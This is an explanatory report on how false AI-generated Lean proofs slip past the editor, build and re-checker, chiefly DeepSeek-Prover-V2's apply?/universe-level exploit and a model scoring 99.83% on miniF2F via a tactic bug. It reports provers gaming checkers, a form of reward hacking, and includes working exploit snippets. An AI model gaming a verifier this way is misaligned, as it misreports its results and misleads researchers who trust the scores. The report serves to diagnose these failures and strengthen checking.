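# How incorrect machine-generated proofs get past proof-assistant checks, and which safeguards catch them

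## What has to happen before a proof assistant can call a theorem proved?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, which is precise enough for a computer to test every step against fixed rules. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the best known. A mathematician can translate an argument on paper into such a language, and if the checker accepts the translation, nobody has to referee the individual steps. Lean users share a large library, Mathlib, which held about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in 2026, according to *Introduction to Lean*, a university lecture from that year.

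Lean checks proofs with a small component called the kernel, which compares a finished proof with the rules of the logic. The front end is everything between the user and the kernel: the parser that reads the text, the code that fills in what the text leaves out, the messages, and the editor display. Users almost always look at the front end, and so do many AI pipelines, which read a list of messages or an exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure).

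That habit has become riskier. Developers now train AI provers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when a checker passes its proof. A model that stumbles on a flaw in the checker can learn to exploit it repeatedly, as Rute (2025) warned in *A better Lean checker*, a proposal on the Lean community's chat forum. The claims being checked have also become more important. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion, and formulated its results fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). One day later, Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which included a screenshot of Lean's blue check marks beside a proof that made no sense.

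### From text to record

Take a Lean file with a single line in it:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl
```

The theorem's name is `four`. Its statement comes after the colon, and its proof comes after the `:=`. In Lean, `2 + 2 = 4` is a type, whereas in most programming languages it would be an expression that evaluates to true or false. A proof is an object of that type. Abramov (2025) explains this idea for programmers in *Beyond Booleans*. Proving the theorem means constructing such an object, and checking the proof means confirming that the object has that type.

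Lean first parses the text, according to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference. The parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, in which the `+` in `2 + 2` is still only a symbol between two numerals. Users can define new notation in any command, and the parser applies it from the next command on, so the same characters can parse differently in two files. If the text is malformed, the parser puts a placeholder in the tree and can continue.

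The elaborator then translates the syntax into a complete term of Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the language people write in and leaves nothing implicit. For `four`, it determines that 2 and 4 are natural numbers and that `+` is addition on them. Lightly abbreviated, the statement becomes `@Eq Nat (2 + 2) 4`, which is equality applied to the type of natural numbers and two of its members. In the full term, which is much longer, even the plus sign becomes a call to a general operation, with an extra argument (called an instance) that fixes which function `+` stands for on these numbers.

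The elaborator also has to process the proof. The word `by` makes it run tactics, commands that build part of a proof automatically. Tactics work on a list of goals, the statements still to be proved, which here contains only `2 + 2 = 4`. The tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, tries to prove this goal with `Eq.refl`, the only basic way to construct a proof of an equality. For any `a`, the term `Eq.refl a` proves only `a = a`.

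`Eq.refl` can prove `2 + 2 = 4` even though the two sides look different. Kyle Miller explained the steps for a similar example, 2 + 3 = 5, in reply to Pocock (2023), in *Eq.refl synthesised terms*, and the same steps apply here. The elaborator starts with an unknown, `?a`, and tries to match `?a = ?a` with `2 + 2 = 4`. Matching the left sides sets `?a` to `2 + 2`, so on the right `2 + 2` has to agree with `4`. The elaborator computes both and gets 4 each time, so no goals remain. The finished proof term is `@Eq.refl Nat (2 + 2)`.

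Only now does the kernel come in. It receives the name, the statement and the proof term:

```
four : @Eq Nat (2 + 2) 4 := @Eq.refl Nat (2 + 2)
```

There are no unknowns left and no tactics, so the word `rfl` in the source file no longer matters. The kernel works out that the proof term has type `2 + 2 = 2 + 2`, compares this with the stated type `2 + 2 = 4`, and must therefore establish for itself that `2 + 2` and `4` are equal by definition. Johan Commelin described the basic method in answer to Rothgang (2024), in *Why is `2+2=4 := rfl`?*: unfold the definitions until both sides agree. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number. Writing S(n) for the number after n, the two rules are a + 0 = a and a + S(b) = S(a + b), and so

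2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

In practice the kernel takes a shortcut by using built-in fast arithmetic, as Miller noted. But the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026), warn that older versions of GMP, the arithmetic library Lean uses, have bugs that can produce unsound results in corner cases.

Different tactics can produce different proof terms for the same theorem. In an example from *Introduction to Lean*, proving `2 + 2 = 4` with `by decide` instead of `by rfl` gives the kernel the term `of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`. To check this term, the kernel has to run a small decision procedure on `2 + 2 = 4` and confirm that the result is true. The kernel accepts either term. A short proof term can require a long computation, so the length of a proof is a poor guide to how much work the kernel had to do.

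Once the kernel has accepted the term, Lean adds `four` to the environment, its record of the definitions, axioms and theorems accepted so far. Later commands can then cite it by name. Current versions follow this order a little less strictly. *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) describes how they process proofs and kernel checks in parallel with other work and keep a theorem's statement separate from its full record, so Lean can go on to the next command while the kernel is still checking the last one.

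When Lean reaches the end of the file, it writes the file's additions to the environment, including the statement of `four` and its proof term, into an .olean file. When another file imports the first, Lean loads the .olean file without rechecking the proof in the kernel.

During the same run, the elaborator also keeps a message log of information, warnings and errors, and a set of annotations that the editor uses to display goals and types. Most users judge a proof by these messages and annotations. But the message log and the environment are separate, and no rule of the logic forces them to agree. If a bug in the front end loses an error message, the log looks clean whatever the environment contains.

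### Placeholders, axioms and code that runs during compilation

People rarely write a long proof from top to bottom. They leave holes, and the word for a hole in Lean is `sorry`. It closes any goal at all:

```
theorem five : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
```

When a proof contains `sorry`, Lean prints a warning that the declaration uses it but still records the theorem. The kernel accepts the proof because `sorry` stands for an axiom, `sorryAx`, which supplies an object of any type. Lean also uses this axiom to fill in unfinished proofs. A theorem can therefore pass the kernel check and appear in the environment without anybody having proved it.

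An axiom is a constant that Lean accepts without proof. Mathematics in Lean normally rests on three axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other; `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type; `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient. Users may declare more, but Lean cannot check that the new ones are consistent with the rest. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual gives a two-line example that declares an axiom that False (the proposition with no proof) holds, then uses it to prove 2 = 5. Lean tracks dependencies, so users can look up which axioms a theorem rests on, directly or through other theorems.

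Metaprogramming is Lean code that runs while Lean compiles a file. Tactics are metaprograms, and so are many notations. Developers of most proof assistants write this layer in a separate language, but Lean's is mostly written in Lean itself, and users can extend it in the same file as their theorems (Paulino et al., *Lean 4 Metaprogramming*). Mathematicians like this because they can build their own automation. It also means that a file presented as a proof is a program that can change notation, read and write files, and use low-level functions to add a theorem to the environment without the kernel checking it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It puts AI-generated proofs that no person has reviewed in the malicious class.

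### Why the trust sits in a small kernel

The code for Lean's tactics, notation and elaboration runs to tens of thousands of lines and contains bugs. Lean's designers did not try to get all of it right, because every proof ends up as a term that a separate, much smaller program, called the kernel, checks. Logicians call this the de Bruijn criterion. The kernel should reject a wrong term even if the tactic that produced it is complicated, badly written or machine-generated. A small kernel is also easier to reimplement, and programmers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean.

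According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, the worst result of a bug in a tactic is a confusing error message, never an incorrect proof. That is right about terms that reach the kernel, but it is less reassuring for somebody who reads only messages, because a tactic bug can also lead to no message. *Trust*, a chapter of the online book *Type Checking in Lean 4*, gives a more careful account. A user who exports a proof and checks the export with a kernel has to trust the logic, that kernel and the machine it runs on. A user who skips the export also has to trust the elaborator, the parser and the rest of the front end.

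A soundness bug, one of two kinds of error this report distinguishes, lets the kernel itself accept a false theorem. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`. According to the account that skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False three days later, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. The kernel had been mishandling certain nested data types. Since everything follows from False, the bug could have been used to prove any theorem, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms. In August the developers fixed another soundness bug, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models.

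A user-interface bug is an error in what the front end reports, while the kernel has accepted nothing false. In 2025, for example, false proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 drew no error, although Lean had recorded no theorem. Checking the record is enough to catch such a bug, because the record is still correct. A soundness bug corrupts the record itself, so the remedy is a corrected kernel or a different one. A misleading display does not by itself show where the fault is. In the Fermat case, Trail of Bits traced the fault to a low-level function for slicing strings and stressed that it was not a kernel soundness issue.

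### Where people and programs read the outcome

Lean users and AI pipelines learn the fate of a proof in five main places:

- The editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem, as a sign that the kernel has accepted its proof.
- A REPL, a program that sends code to Lean, returns Lean's messages to whatever software called it.
- A build check, in Lean the command `lake build`, compiles the project in batch, prints messages and returns an exit code.
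- An axiom report, from the command `#print axioms four`, lists every axiom on which `four` depends, directly or indirectly.
- A re-checker such as lean4checker reads the stored proofs from the .olean file and runs them through the kernel again.

None of these answers the plain question "is it proved?", because that question is really three.

The proof assistant must have recorded the theorem. To confirm this, one has to look for the theorem by name in the environment or in the .olean file. A clean message log is indirect evidence at best. A re-checker replays only what it finds in the file, so it reports no error if the theorem is missing. Rute made this point in response to people who thought lean4checker would have caught the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs.

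A theorem's proof is valid only if the kernel has accepted the proof term, the proof doesn't exploit a soundness bug in the kernel, and the proof rests on acceptable axioms. The proof assistant recorded the theorem `five` above even though its proof relies on an unacceptable axiom.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, because it has no access to the informal statement. Rute gave a two-line example. The first line redefines `+` on the natural numbers as multiplication, by swapping the instance that the elaborator attaches to the plus sign. The second states `1 + 0 = 0` and proves it by `rfl`. Lean records the theorem, and the proof is valid because one times zero is zero. The theorem passes the build, lean4checker and the axiom report, and Lean still displays it as `1 + 0 = 0` when a user prints it.

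## How did DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false proofs pass the editor, the build and the re-checker?

In spring 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote false proofs, and the editor, the build and lean4checker reported no problem with them. Unlike redefining the plus sign, which leaves a theorem in Lean's environment, these proofs left nothing there.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025. It takes a formal statement in Lean and writes a proof. It comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters (7B and 671B). Both can either write the Lean code straight away or first draft a plan in ordinary mathematical language. According to DeepSeek's model card, training included a reinforcement learning stage in which each proof was marked only as correct or incorrect. The card reports that the 671B model solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, which contains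 school-level competition problems, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The earlier provers in DeepSeek's comparison had solved at most 8 problems on a slightly smaller version of PutnamBench.

DeepSeek ran these tests on Lean 4.9.0, a version from the previous summer, and left out nine incompatible PutnamBench problems. In the first version of its paper, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", DeepSeek reported that the 7B model, writing code without a plan, had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had missed, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a Mathlib function that converts a cardinal (the size of a possibly infinite set) into a natural number. DeepSeek credited this habit with solving problems that need "nuanced manipulation of cardinal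 values".

Even before anybody ran the proofs, the scores were odd enough to justify reading those from the 7B model. With 1,024 attempts per problem and no plan, it solved 23 PutnamBench problems, while the 671B model solved 16. With a plan, the large model rose to 49 and the small one fell to 11. Planning had helped both models on miniF2F.

### Two proofs in an appendix

The appendix of the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper printed two PutnamBench proofs by the 7B model, and both relied on the tactic `apply?`. Wang Jingting read them on May 1 and reported the result in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) had opened on the Lean community's chat forum the day before. When a user is stuck and types `apply?`, Lean searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and prints them as suggestions. A finished proof seldom needs the tactic, because the user replaces it with whatever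 it found.

The first of the two problems, from the 2005 competition, concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If some a × b block of the matrix consists entirely of ones, one has to show that ab ≤ n. The model's proof is a short chain:

ab = toNat(ab) ≤ toNat(n) = n.

The outer steps only convert numbers into cardinals and back. The inequality in the middle is what needs proving, and the proof has `apply?` there. The proof never uses the assumption that the rows are orthogonal. Without that assumption the claim is false, because a matrix full of ones has a block containing n² ones.

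It took about a day to find out why the false proofs had passed. At first people blamed the REPL, which DeepSeek had used to run its proofs. Another theory was that `apply?` printed so many suggestions that they crowded out the error messages; on one miniF2F problem the output ran to about 800 lines. Auguste Poiroux checked all the released miniF2F proofs through the REPL on Lean 4.9.0 and reported no issues, but Pietro Monticone soon pointed out that one of them contained a failed `apply?`. Poiroux's check had missed it because, like DeepSeek's, it relied on Lean's messages. A server that the Numina project maintains for checking Lean proofs did better, classing the first appendix proof as valid only if `sorry` is allowed.

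### A theorem that vanishes

On May 2, Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the failure to a few lines. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, shortened them further so that they no longer needed Mathlib:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean should reject this, but version 4.9.0 printed some suggestions from `apply?` and no error or warning.

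The second line of the example causes an error unrelated to `False`. Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. `Type 0` contains ordinary types such as the natural numbers, `Type 1` contains `Type 0`, and so on. The underscore in `Type _` tells Lean to work out the level, but nothing in this proof determines it, so Lean generates a name, `u_1`, and treats the level as a parameter. A proof may use a level parameter only if it occurs in the statement or the user declares it explicitly. The statement `False` has no such parameter, so Lean should report an error about `u_1`.

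`Cardinal.toNat` causes the same problem because every cardinal belongs to some universe, and the model's proofs left that universe unspecified. So in DeepSeek's examples, the function contributed nothing to the mathematics and only introduced the universe error.

The third line supplies a `sorry`. On this goal `apply?` finds 23 lemmas that might be a step towards `False`, but none that finishes the proof. That is far too few to crowd anything out, which rules out the theory that they did. `apply?` prints the suggestions and then closes the goal with `sorry` anyway. In the thread that Jiang had started, Eric Wieser explained that this is likely because people would otherwise see an annoying "unsolved goals" error on the goal they were working on.

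People write ordinary `sorry`s in Lean, but Lean also inserts its own, called a synthetic `sorry`, as a placeholder when something goes wrong, so that it can continue processing the file. To keep one mistake from producing a long string of errors, Lean hides any later error message that contains a synthetic `sorry`. This is sensible as long as the code that inserts the placeholder has already logged an error, but in Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` inserted one without logging an error.

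Zhu traced what happens next through Lean's source code:

1. The elaborator finishes the proof, which now contains both the stray level `u_1` and the synthetic `sorry`.
2. A check for stray levels finds `u_1` and raises the universe error. The message contains the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean does not display it.
3. The error still stops the elaboration of `f`. The next step would have passed the theorem to the kernel, added it to the environment and issued the warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. Lean never reaches that step.

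Lean should have shown two messages, a universe error and a warning about the `sorry`. It showed neither, because the `sorry` hid the error and the error stopped Lean before it could give the warning. The proof never reached the kernel, although some people in the discussion wrote that the kernel had rejected it.

Each fault produces a message when it occurs without the other. Monticone found that on Lean 4.9.0, a bare `apply?` on the goal `False` produces the usual warning about `sorry`. If an ordinary `sorry` replaces `apply?` with the universe error still present, Lean reports the universe error. Zhu also removed `apply?` and wrote the synthetic `sorry` by hand, and Lean still reported no error. Changing one setting so that Lean treated it as an ordinary `sorry` brought the error back. This is convincing evidence for the mechanism, because only the label on the `sorry` had changed.

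It also helps explain why the model did not use `apply?` everywhere if it can close any goal, a question Jason Rute had raised early on. On its own, `apply?` would have triggered a warning. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the model's predecessor and left DeepSeek before the new one was finished, said that the predecessor's checking code relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new model's should have worked the same way. Only a proof that combined `apply?` with an open universe level would have passed.

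Nobody outside DeepSeek knows when the model first wrote such a combination. Xin had never seen `apply?` in the predecessor's proofs, but a model that samples very large numbers of proofs only has to find the combination once by chance. The pseudonymous developer GasStationManager, replying to Rute (2025) in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, expected any prover trained by reinforcement learning to keep using such a trick after finding it.

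### What the checks returned

Zhu, Morrison and others ran the standard checks on `f`, or on one of DeepSeek's false proofs, in Lean 4.9.0:

| Check | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | No errors, no warnings | Lean hid one message and never issued the other |
| `lake build --wfail` | Exit code 0 (success) | It depends on the same messages |
| lean4checker | Exit code 0 (success) | The .olean file contains no `f` to re-check |
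| `#print axioms` | Error: unknown constant | The command looks the theorem up by name |
| Using `f` in another proof | Error: unknown identifier | Same reason |

The build result is serious because `--wfail` is a strict setting that makes a build fail on any warning, and many projects automatically accept new code when their build succeeds. Zhu put the first of the two Putnam proofs into a small demonstration project, where it passed the automatic tests without any warnings.

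Rute still calls lean4checker the gold standard in general, although it re-checks only the theorems that it finds in the file.

`#print axioms` catches the error by accident, one might say. The command cannot find the theorem, so it prints an error in place of a list of axioms. A person would notice at once. A script that searches the output for the word `sorryAx` would not find it, and would pass the proof. Whether an axiom report protects a pipeline from this failure therefore depends on how the pipeline treats an error from the command. (`#print axioms` also had a bug of its own in Lean 4.19, which Zhu came across while investigating. DeepSeek's model did not exploit it.)

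The last row shows why mathematicians who write Lean by hand were unlikely to be harmed. They usually prove a lemma in order to use it, and the first attempt to use `f` fails. In a benchmark, the model proves an isolated statement, the pipeline records a success, and nobody uses the theorem again.

### The fix, and a second version of the bug

Lean's developers had already removed the fault from newer versions when the discussion began. Zhu knew of no earlier report of it and had to search the code history to find the change that fixed it, number 5402, released in Lean 4.13.0. The change moved the check for stray universe levels to a later stage and let elaboration continue after such an error, so Lean now adds `f` to the environment with its `sorry` and shows the usual warning. Morrison ran an autograder on Lean 4.9.0, which still had the fault, and on 4.15.0. It reported that the submission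 did not contain the declaration on 4.9.0, and that the proof contained `sorry` on 4.15.0.

But the change did nothing about `apply?`, which went on inserting synthetic `sorry`s without logging an error. Within hours of finding it, Zhu had a new example that worked on the current release:

```
partial def g :
  have : False := by apply?
  False := g
```

`partial` marks a function that may run forever. Since `g` is not a function, Lean should have reported an error, but it printed nothing. Zhu reported this second case on May 3, and two days later Morrison announced a fix planned for Lean 4.20. Upgrading from 4.9.0 to the latest version at the time would alone still have left users with a form of the bug.

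When the forum user RexWang ran DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions on a newer version of Lean, 4.19.0, 73 of them failed. Most failed because Mathlib had since renamed theorems they used, and others because tactics behaved differently or computations hit resource limits. These failures don't mean the proofs are wrong, but they show why AI developers stay on one old version for a long time and so keep its bugs.

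### How many results were wrong?

Readers identified three false proofs, the two in the appendix and one in the miniF2F archive that DeepSeek had released. The second appendix proof is a slightly doubtful case because it has an indentation error as printed and Zhu could not get it to run, but it contains the same combination of a lemma about cardinals followed by `apply?`.

The miniF2F archive was easy to check because it was public. It held 439 solutions, 217 to test problems and 222 to validation problems. David Xu searched its text and found `apply?` in only one file. The theorem in that file is that if n non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. The model's proof relies on the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, but has `apply?` where that inequality should be proved.

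Xu then ran `#print axioms` on all 439 theorems, and two failed. One was the false proof. The other needed more memory than Xu's laptop had (RexWang measured about 17.8 gigabytes), and it passed on a larger machine. GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify, an autograder, to Lean 4.9.0, ran it overnight and got the same result. So 438 of the 439 proofs were sound. The false proof was for a validation problem, so DeepSeek lost one solution out of 222 on the validation problems, and its headline score of 88.9% on the test problems did not change.

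The PutnamBench proofs took longer to check because DeepSeek had not published them, and George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, had to get them from the company. Meanwhile, InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, as writing that the forum discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". On May 6, Kevin Buzzard asked for a reliable count of the valid ones, but nobody had one. Rute guessed that it would end up very close to 49, because only one miniF2F proof had been bad and DeepSeek itself had described the trick with cardinals as peculiar to the 7B model.

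Rute's guess was good. On June 3 Tsoukalas reported that all 49 proofs had passed SafeVerify. But Tsoukalas had also compared the proofs with the original problems and found that small mistakes in two of the 49 formal statements made them much easier than they should have been. DeepSeek received the corrected statements, and the official result became 47 out of 657, still a record by a wide margin. Glazer's worry was justified for the two proofs in the appendix but not for the proofs behind the headline number.

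The two lost problems had valid proofs but faulty statements, and `apply?` was not involved. Joseph Myers had asked about faulty statements on the first day of the discussion, before anyone had noticed `apply?`. He later added that mistakes in a benchmark can also count against a model, because some make a statement false and therefore unprovable. *ProofGate*, a later audit of several Lean provers that includes DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs, argues more generally that published scores mix up whether a proof is sound, whether the formal statement matches the problem, and whether the statement is trivially true.

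A copy of DeepSeek's model card from May 2026 still gives the uncorrected figure of 49 of 658. Tsoukalas checked only the 49 submitted proofs. The 7B model's solutions to 13 more problems, which had raised the total to 62, have no comparable confirmation.

### Was the large model affected too?

DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025 and acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It added that this behaviour is "noticeably absent in the outputs generated in the 671B version". GasStationManager described the revision in Jiang's thread on August 4.

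The first version of the paper had used nearly the same words about `Cardinal.toNat`. But that function is only one way to leave a universe level open. The false miniF2F proof did it with `Type*`, Mathlib's notation for a type at an arbitrary level. Finding no `Cardinal.toNat` in the large model's output therefore doesn't rule out an exploit of the same bug.

GasStationManager suspected that the large 671B model had written the miniF2F proof. DeepSeek had quietly removed the file from its archive. In the paper's table of miniF2F problems solved by that model, the count for one algebra category of the validation problems also fell, from 18 in the original to 17 of 18 in the revision, so the large model presumably wrote the removed proof.

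A careful reader of the original caption might reasonably object that the table doesn't deserve much weight.

According to that caption, DeepSeek collected the validation results throughout training and ran the finished 671B model only on the problems that were still unsolved. That last run added two solutions, neither of them in algebra, the false proof's category. The other 220 solutions, including all 18 in algebra, cover 90.2% of the validation problems. The paper gives the same success rate for a training pipeline that combined DeepSeek's general-purpose model with a 7B prover. So a small model may well have written the false miniF2F proof too.

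The test problems and PutnamBench are better evidence because the 671B model produced those solutions itself. None of its 217 test proofs contains `apply?`, and all 49 of its PutnamBench proofs passed SafeVerify, so none of these 266 proofs uses the exploit. The model may have used it during training, in attempts that DeepSeek never released, but no published evidence suggests that it did.

### Whose fault was it?

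People were arguing about who was responsible before anyone understood the bug. On May 1 Rute wrote that an AI agent had probably found and exploited a bug in Lean, and initially called it a "soundness bug". The mathematician Patrick Massot objected that nothing was wrong with the kernel, and mainly blamed an AI pipeline "that simply doesn't check the Lean kernel accepts the proof". Rute withdrew the term and apologised for being too sensationalist, but still argued that if the ordinary tools can all report success on a false proof, the problem is serious even with a perfect kernel, because hardly any Lean users export their proofs to an external checker.

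On May 1, Zhu thought the REPL was to blame, which would have made this a bug in DeepSeek's pipeline. A day later it was clear that the editor and `lake build` failed in the same way, and Zhu retracted much of the earlier view because the REPL had only passed on Lean's output.

Morrison agreed that Lean had a bad bug, since it had accepted a text that appears to prove `False`, but considered it a user-interface bug because nobody could use the apparent proof for anything. Morrison held that any AI pipeline or autograder must confirm for itself that the theorem is in the environment. As a comparison, Morrison noted that a user can redefine the word `theorem` so that it does nothing. Lean then accepts a file that claims to prove `False`, and again records no theorem. Lean's developers cannot fix this case, because it relies on users' ordinary freedom to extend Lean's syntax rather than on a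 bug.

Zhu accepted that the kernel does not distinguish the two cases. To a reader, though, a file that redefines `theorem` is plainly suspicious, whereas DeepSeek's false proofs used standard tactics in a standard way and looked innocent. Rute added that few people had suspected this was possible, and that Lean should offer a robust autograder that is easy to use, because otherwise people will be too lazy to use one.

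A smaller disagreement was about `apply?` itself. Zhu wanted it to stop closing goals it cannot prove. Massot did not want to make Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents. Zhu answered that the behaviour confuses people too. Rute agreed, since Lean does not show which tactic a `sorry` came from and a beginner would be unlikely to suspect a search command.

Morrison and Massot have the better argument about what an AI developer should do. Looking the theorem up by name takes little effort and would have stopped all three false proofs. It also catches the redefined `theorem` and any later bug that loses a theorem along with its error message. Repairing Lean closes one such gap at a time, and the `partial` example turned up the day after the first one.

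This is rather harsh on DeepSeek, though. The company relied on Lean's messages, as Poiroux did when checking its work. Rute, who knew the tools well, had assumed that lean4checker would catch the error and learned otherwise from Zhu's test. Nobody had written down for AI researchers that they must also check that the theorem exists. Morrison demonstrated the right check with an autograder that Rob Lewis had written for marking students' homework.

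## Why can the editor, the REPL and the build disagree about the same file?

The editor, the REPL and the build often disagree because they can report on different stages of Lean's work. The goal display shows the state of a proof while tactics are building it. The message list shows what Lean has logged so far, and a build reports on the log after Lean has gone through the whole file. So a proof can look finished in the editor and still fail the build. In the DeepSeek case all three agreed, because Lean had produced no message for any of them to show.

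### The prover that scored 99.83%

On September 30, 2025, Gittis (2025), in *Potential tactic bug*, reported that a model in training had reached 99.83% on miniF2F, and that all its proofs exploited the same bug. The example was a competition problem about the complex number z = (1 + i)/√2, in which one has to show that a product of two sums equals 36. The statement is true. The model's proof, slightly abbreviated here and with comments added, has nothing to do with it:

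```
exfalso                -- goal: False
apply lt_irrefl 2      -- goal: 2 < 2
apply lt_of_lt_of_le   -- goals: 2 < ?b and ?b ≤ 2
bound                  -- closes 2 < ?b
positivity             -- closes ?b ≤ 2
```

The first line replaces the goal with `False`, from which anything follows. No number is less than itself, so a proof of 2 < 2 would prove `False`. The third line splits 2 < 2 into two inequalities involving an unknown number b, and no b can satisfy both.

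`bound`, a Mathlib tactic for proving inequalities, closed the first goal using the lemma that every number is less than its floor plus one. The lemma gives 2 < ⌊2⌋ + 1 = 3, but `bound` did not set b to 3. Since b still had no value, `positivity`, which proves that expressions are not negative, took it to be 0 and proved 0 ≤ 2. Both inequalities are true, but b is 3 in the first and 0 in the second.

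Edward van de Meent suggested in the thread that `bound` never compares what it has proved with the goal, which would have determined b. Writing `exact by bound` instead forces the comparison, and `positivity` then fails as it should. The kernel's error message supports this diagnosis, since it shows a proof of 2 < ⌊2⌋ + 1 where a proof of 2 < 0 should be.

The kernel rejected the proof the first time it checked it, and Lean logged the error. Gittis missed the error because the editor displayed it under the theorem's name, at the top. Gittis always looked with the cursor after the last tactic, where the editor showed only "No Goals". When Kevin Buzzard remarked that checking what one has proved is a subtle question, Gittis answered that a rejection by the kernel was unambiguous. That seems right, since checking the message list or a build's exit code would have revealed the rejection. DeepSeek's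 false proofs, by contrast, never reached the kernel and left no message anywhere.

Tactics that finish but produce proofs the kernel rejects are a familiar problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.20.0 (2025-06-02)* (2025) lists a fix for `grind`, one of Lean's automatic tactics, whose proof terms the kernel had been rejecting.

### What "No goals" means

The goal display lists what remains to be proved at the cursor. An empty list means that the tactics have nothing left to work on there, but the kernel has yet to check that the pieces they produced fit together.

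An empty goal list doesn't mean that the user has reached the end of the proof. In Lean 3, tactic proofs stood between the words `begin` and `end`, and the editor showed party hats when one was finished. Lean 4 has no closing word. In *goals accomplished*, a discussion started by Commelin (2024), Floris van Doorn explained that the difficulty is distinguishing a user who has finished one part of a proof from one who has finished all of it. Commelin proposed adding a closing tactic, `tada` or `qed`, which would print "Goals accomplished" if the goal list was empty. Buzzard already had beginners end their proofs with `done`, which fails if goals remain. Neither would have helped Gittis, since both check the same goal list, which was empty by the last line.

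Sometimes the list of goals itself is wrong. *apply bug* (Rothgang, 2024) and *Weird Behaviour of `apply`* (Wang, 2025) report cases in which a user gives `apply` a lemma and marks a missing argument with the placeholder `?_`, which should become a new goal but doesn't appear in the display. If the user adds a `sorry` for the missing step, Lean reports an error because there are no goals left to prove. In Wang's example, deleting the `sorry` produces a different error, that Lean can't fill the placeholder. Kyle Miller explained that Lean checks for unfilled placeholders only at the end of elaboration and doesn't report them if there are other errors. So the log contains an error whether or not the `sorry` is there.

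### Why an empty message list is weak evidence

Mario Carneiro said in Commelin's thread that Lean reports success "by just not saying anything". Users have to trust that any errors would appear and, Carneiro added, that the editor extension is still running.

A correct proof should produce an empty message list, but the list can also be empty because Lean hasn't finished, Lean has dropped a message, or the editor isn't displaying one. A theorem in the environment is better evidence because, in ordinary use, Lean adds it only after completing the elaboration and sending the result to the kernel. The theorem may still rest on a `sorry`, which an axiom report can find.

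VS Code, the editor most Lean users work in, underlines at most 500 messages, and this limit confused people for several hours in the thread that Jiang had started. On recent versions of Lean, the suggestions from `apply?` in DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof came before the warning about `sorry`, so the editor didn't underline the warning even though Lean had logged it. David Xu ran the same file from the command line and found the warning after all the suggestions, and Auguste Poiroux established that the REPL passes on every message. Lean 4.9.0 did not issue the warning at all, so the file looked much the same in the editor on old and new versions, for unrelated reasons.

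Whether Lean issues a warning can also depend on how it processes the file. In *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, Wieser (2025) wrote two theorems that claim `False`, each using `sorry` inside an automatically generated helper lemma. Both produced a warning when background elaboration was enabled, but only the first did when it was disabled. Lean caches these helpers by statement, so the second theorem reused the first one's lemma and no new `sorry` occurred. A strict build would still have failed because of the first warning, but a grader that assigns warnings to individual theorems would have failed the first theorem and passed the second.

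Lean can also give only a warning where it should report an error. *optConfig causes tactics to be ignored* (Wieser, February 2026) presents a proof that supplies the text "foo" where a lemma expects a number. Lean should have reported a type error, but it only warned that the theorem used `sorry`, so a pipeline that counts only errors would have accepted the proof. Mathlib had added a second form of `apply` whose syntax overlapped with the original's. Anne Baanen suspected that Lean loses the error while trying the two readings in turn, and showed that the error returns if the two forms no longer overlap. Baanen added that workaround to Mathlib and reported the missing error as a Lean bug.

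### The `partial` definition

Unlike DeepSeek's proofs, the second example that Zhu found in May 2025, a definition `g` marked `partial`, has `apply?` in its statement. The type of `g` is `False`, but it includes a small local proof, `have : False := by apply?`, which introduces a synthetic `sorry`. Presumably, Lean's error message that `g` is not a function includes this type, and Lean hides the message because it contains the synthetic `sorry`.

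The repair in Lean 4.13.0 could not prevent this, because it dealt with stray universe levels and `g` has none. Zhu filed the example as issue 8212, and the developers fixed it in Lean 4.20.0 with change 8231, which makes `apply?` close goals with an ordinary `sorry`. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on that version, a synthetic `sorry` requires an error message, and nobody wanted a search command to produce one. A second change, 8230, would have prevented the problem by itself.

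### Blue check marks and unfinished checks

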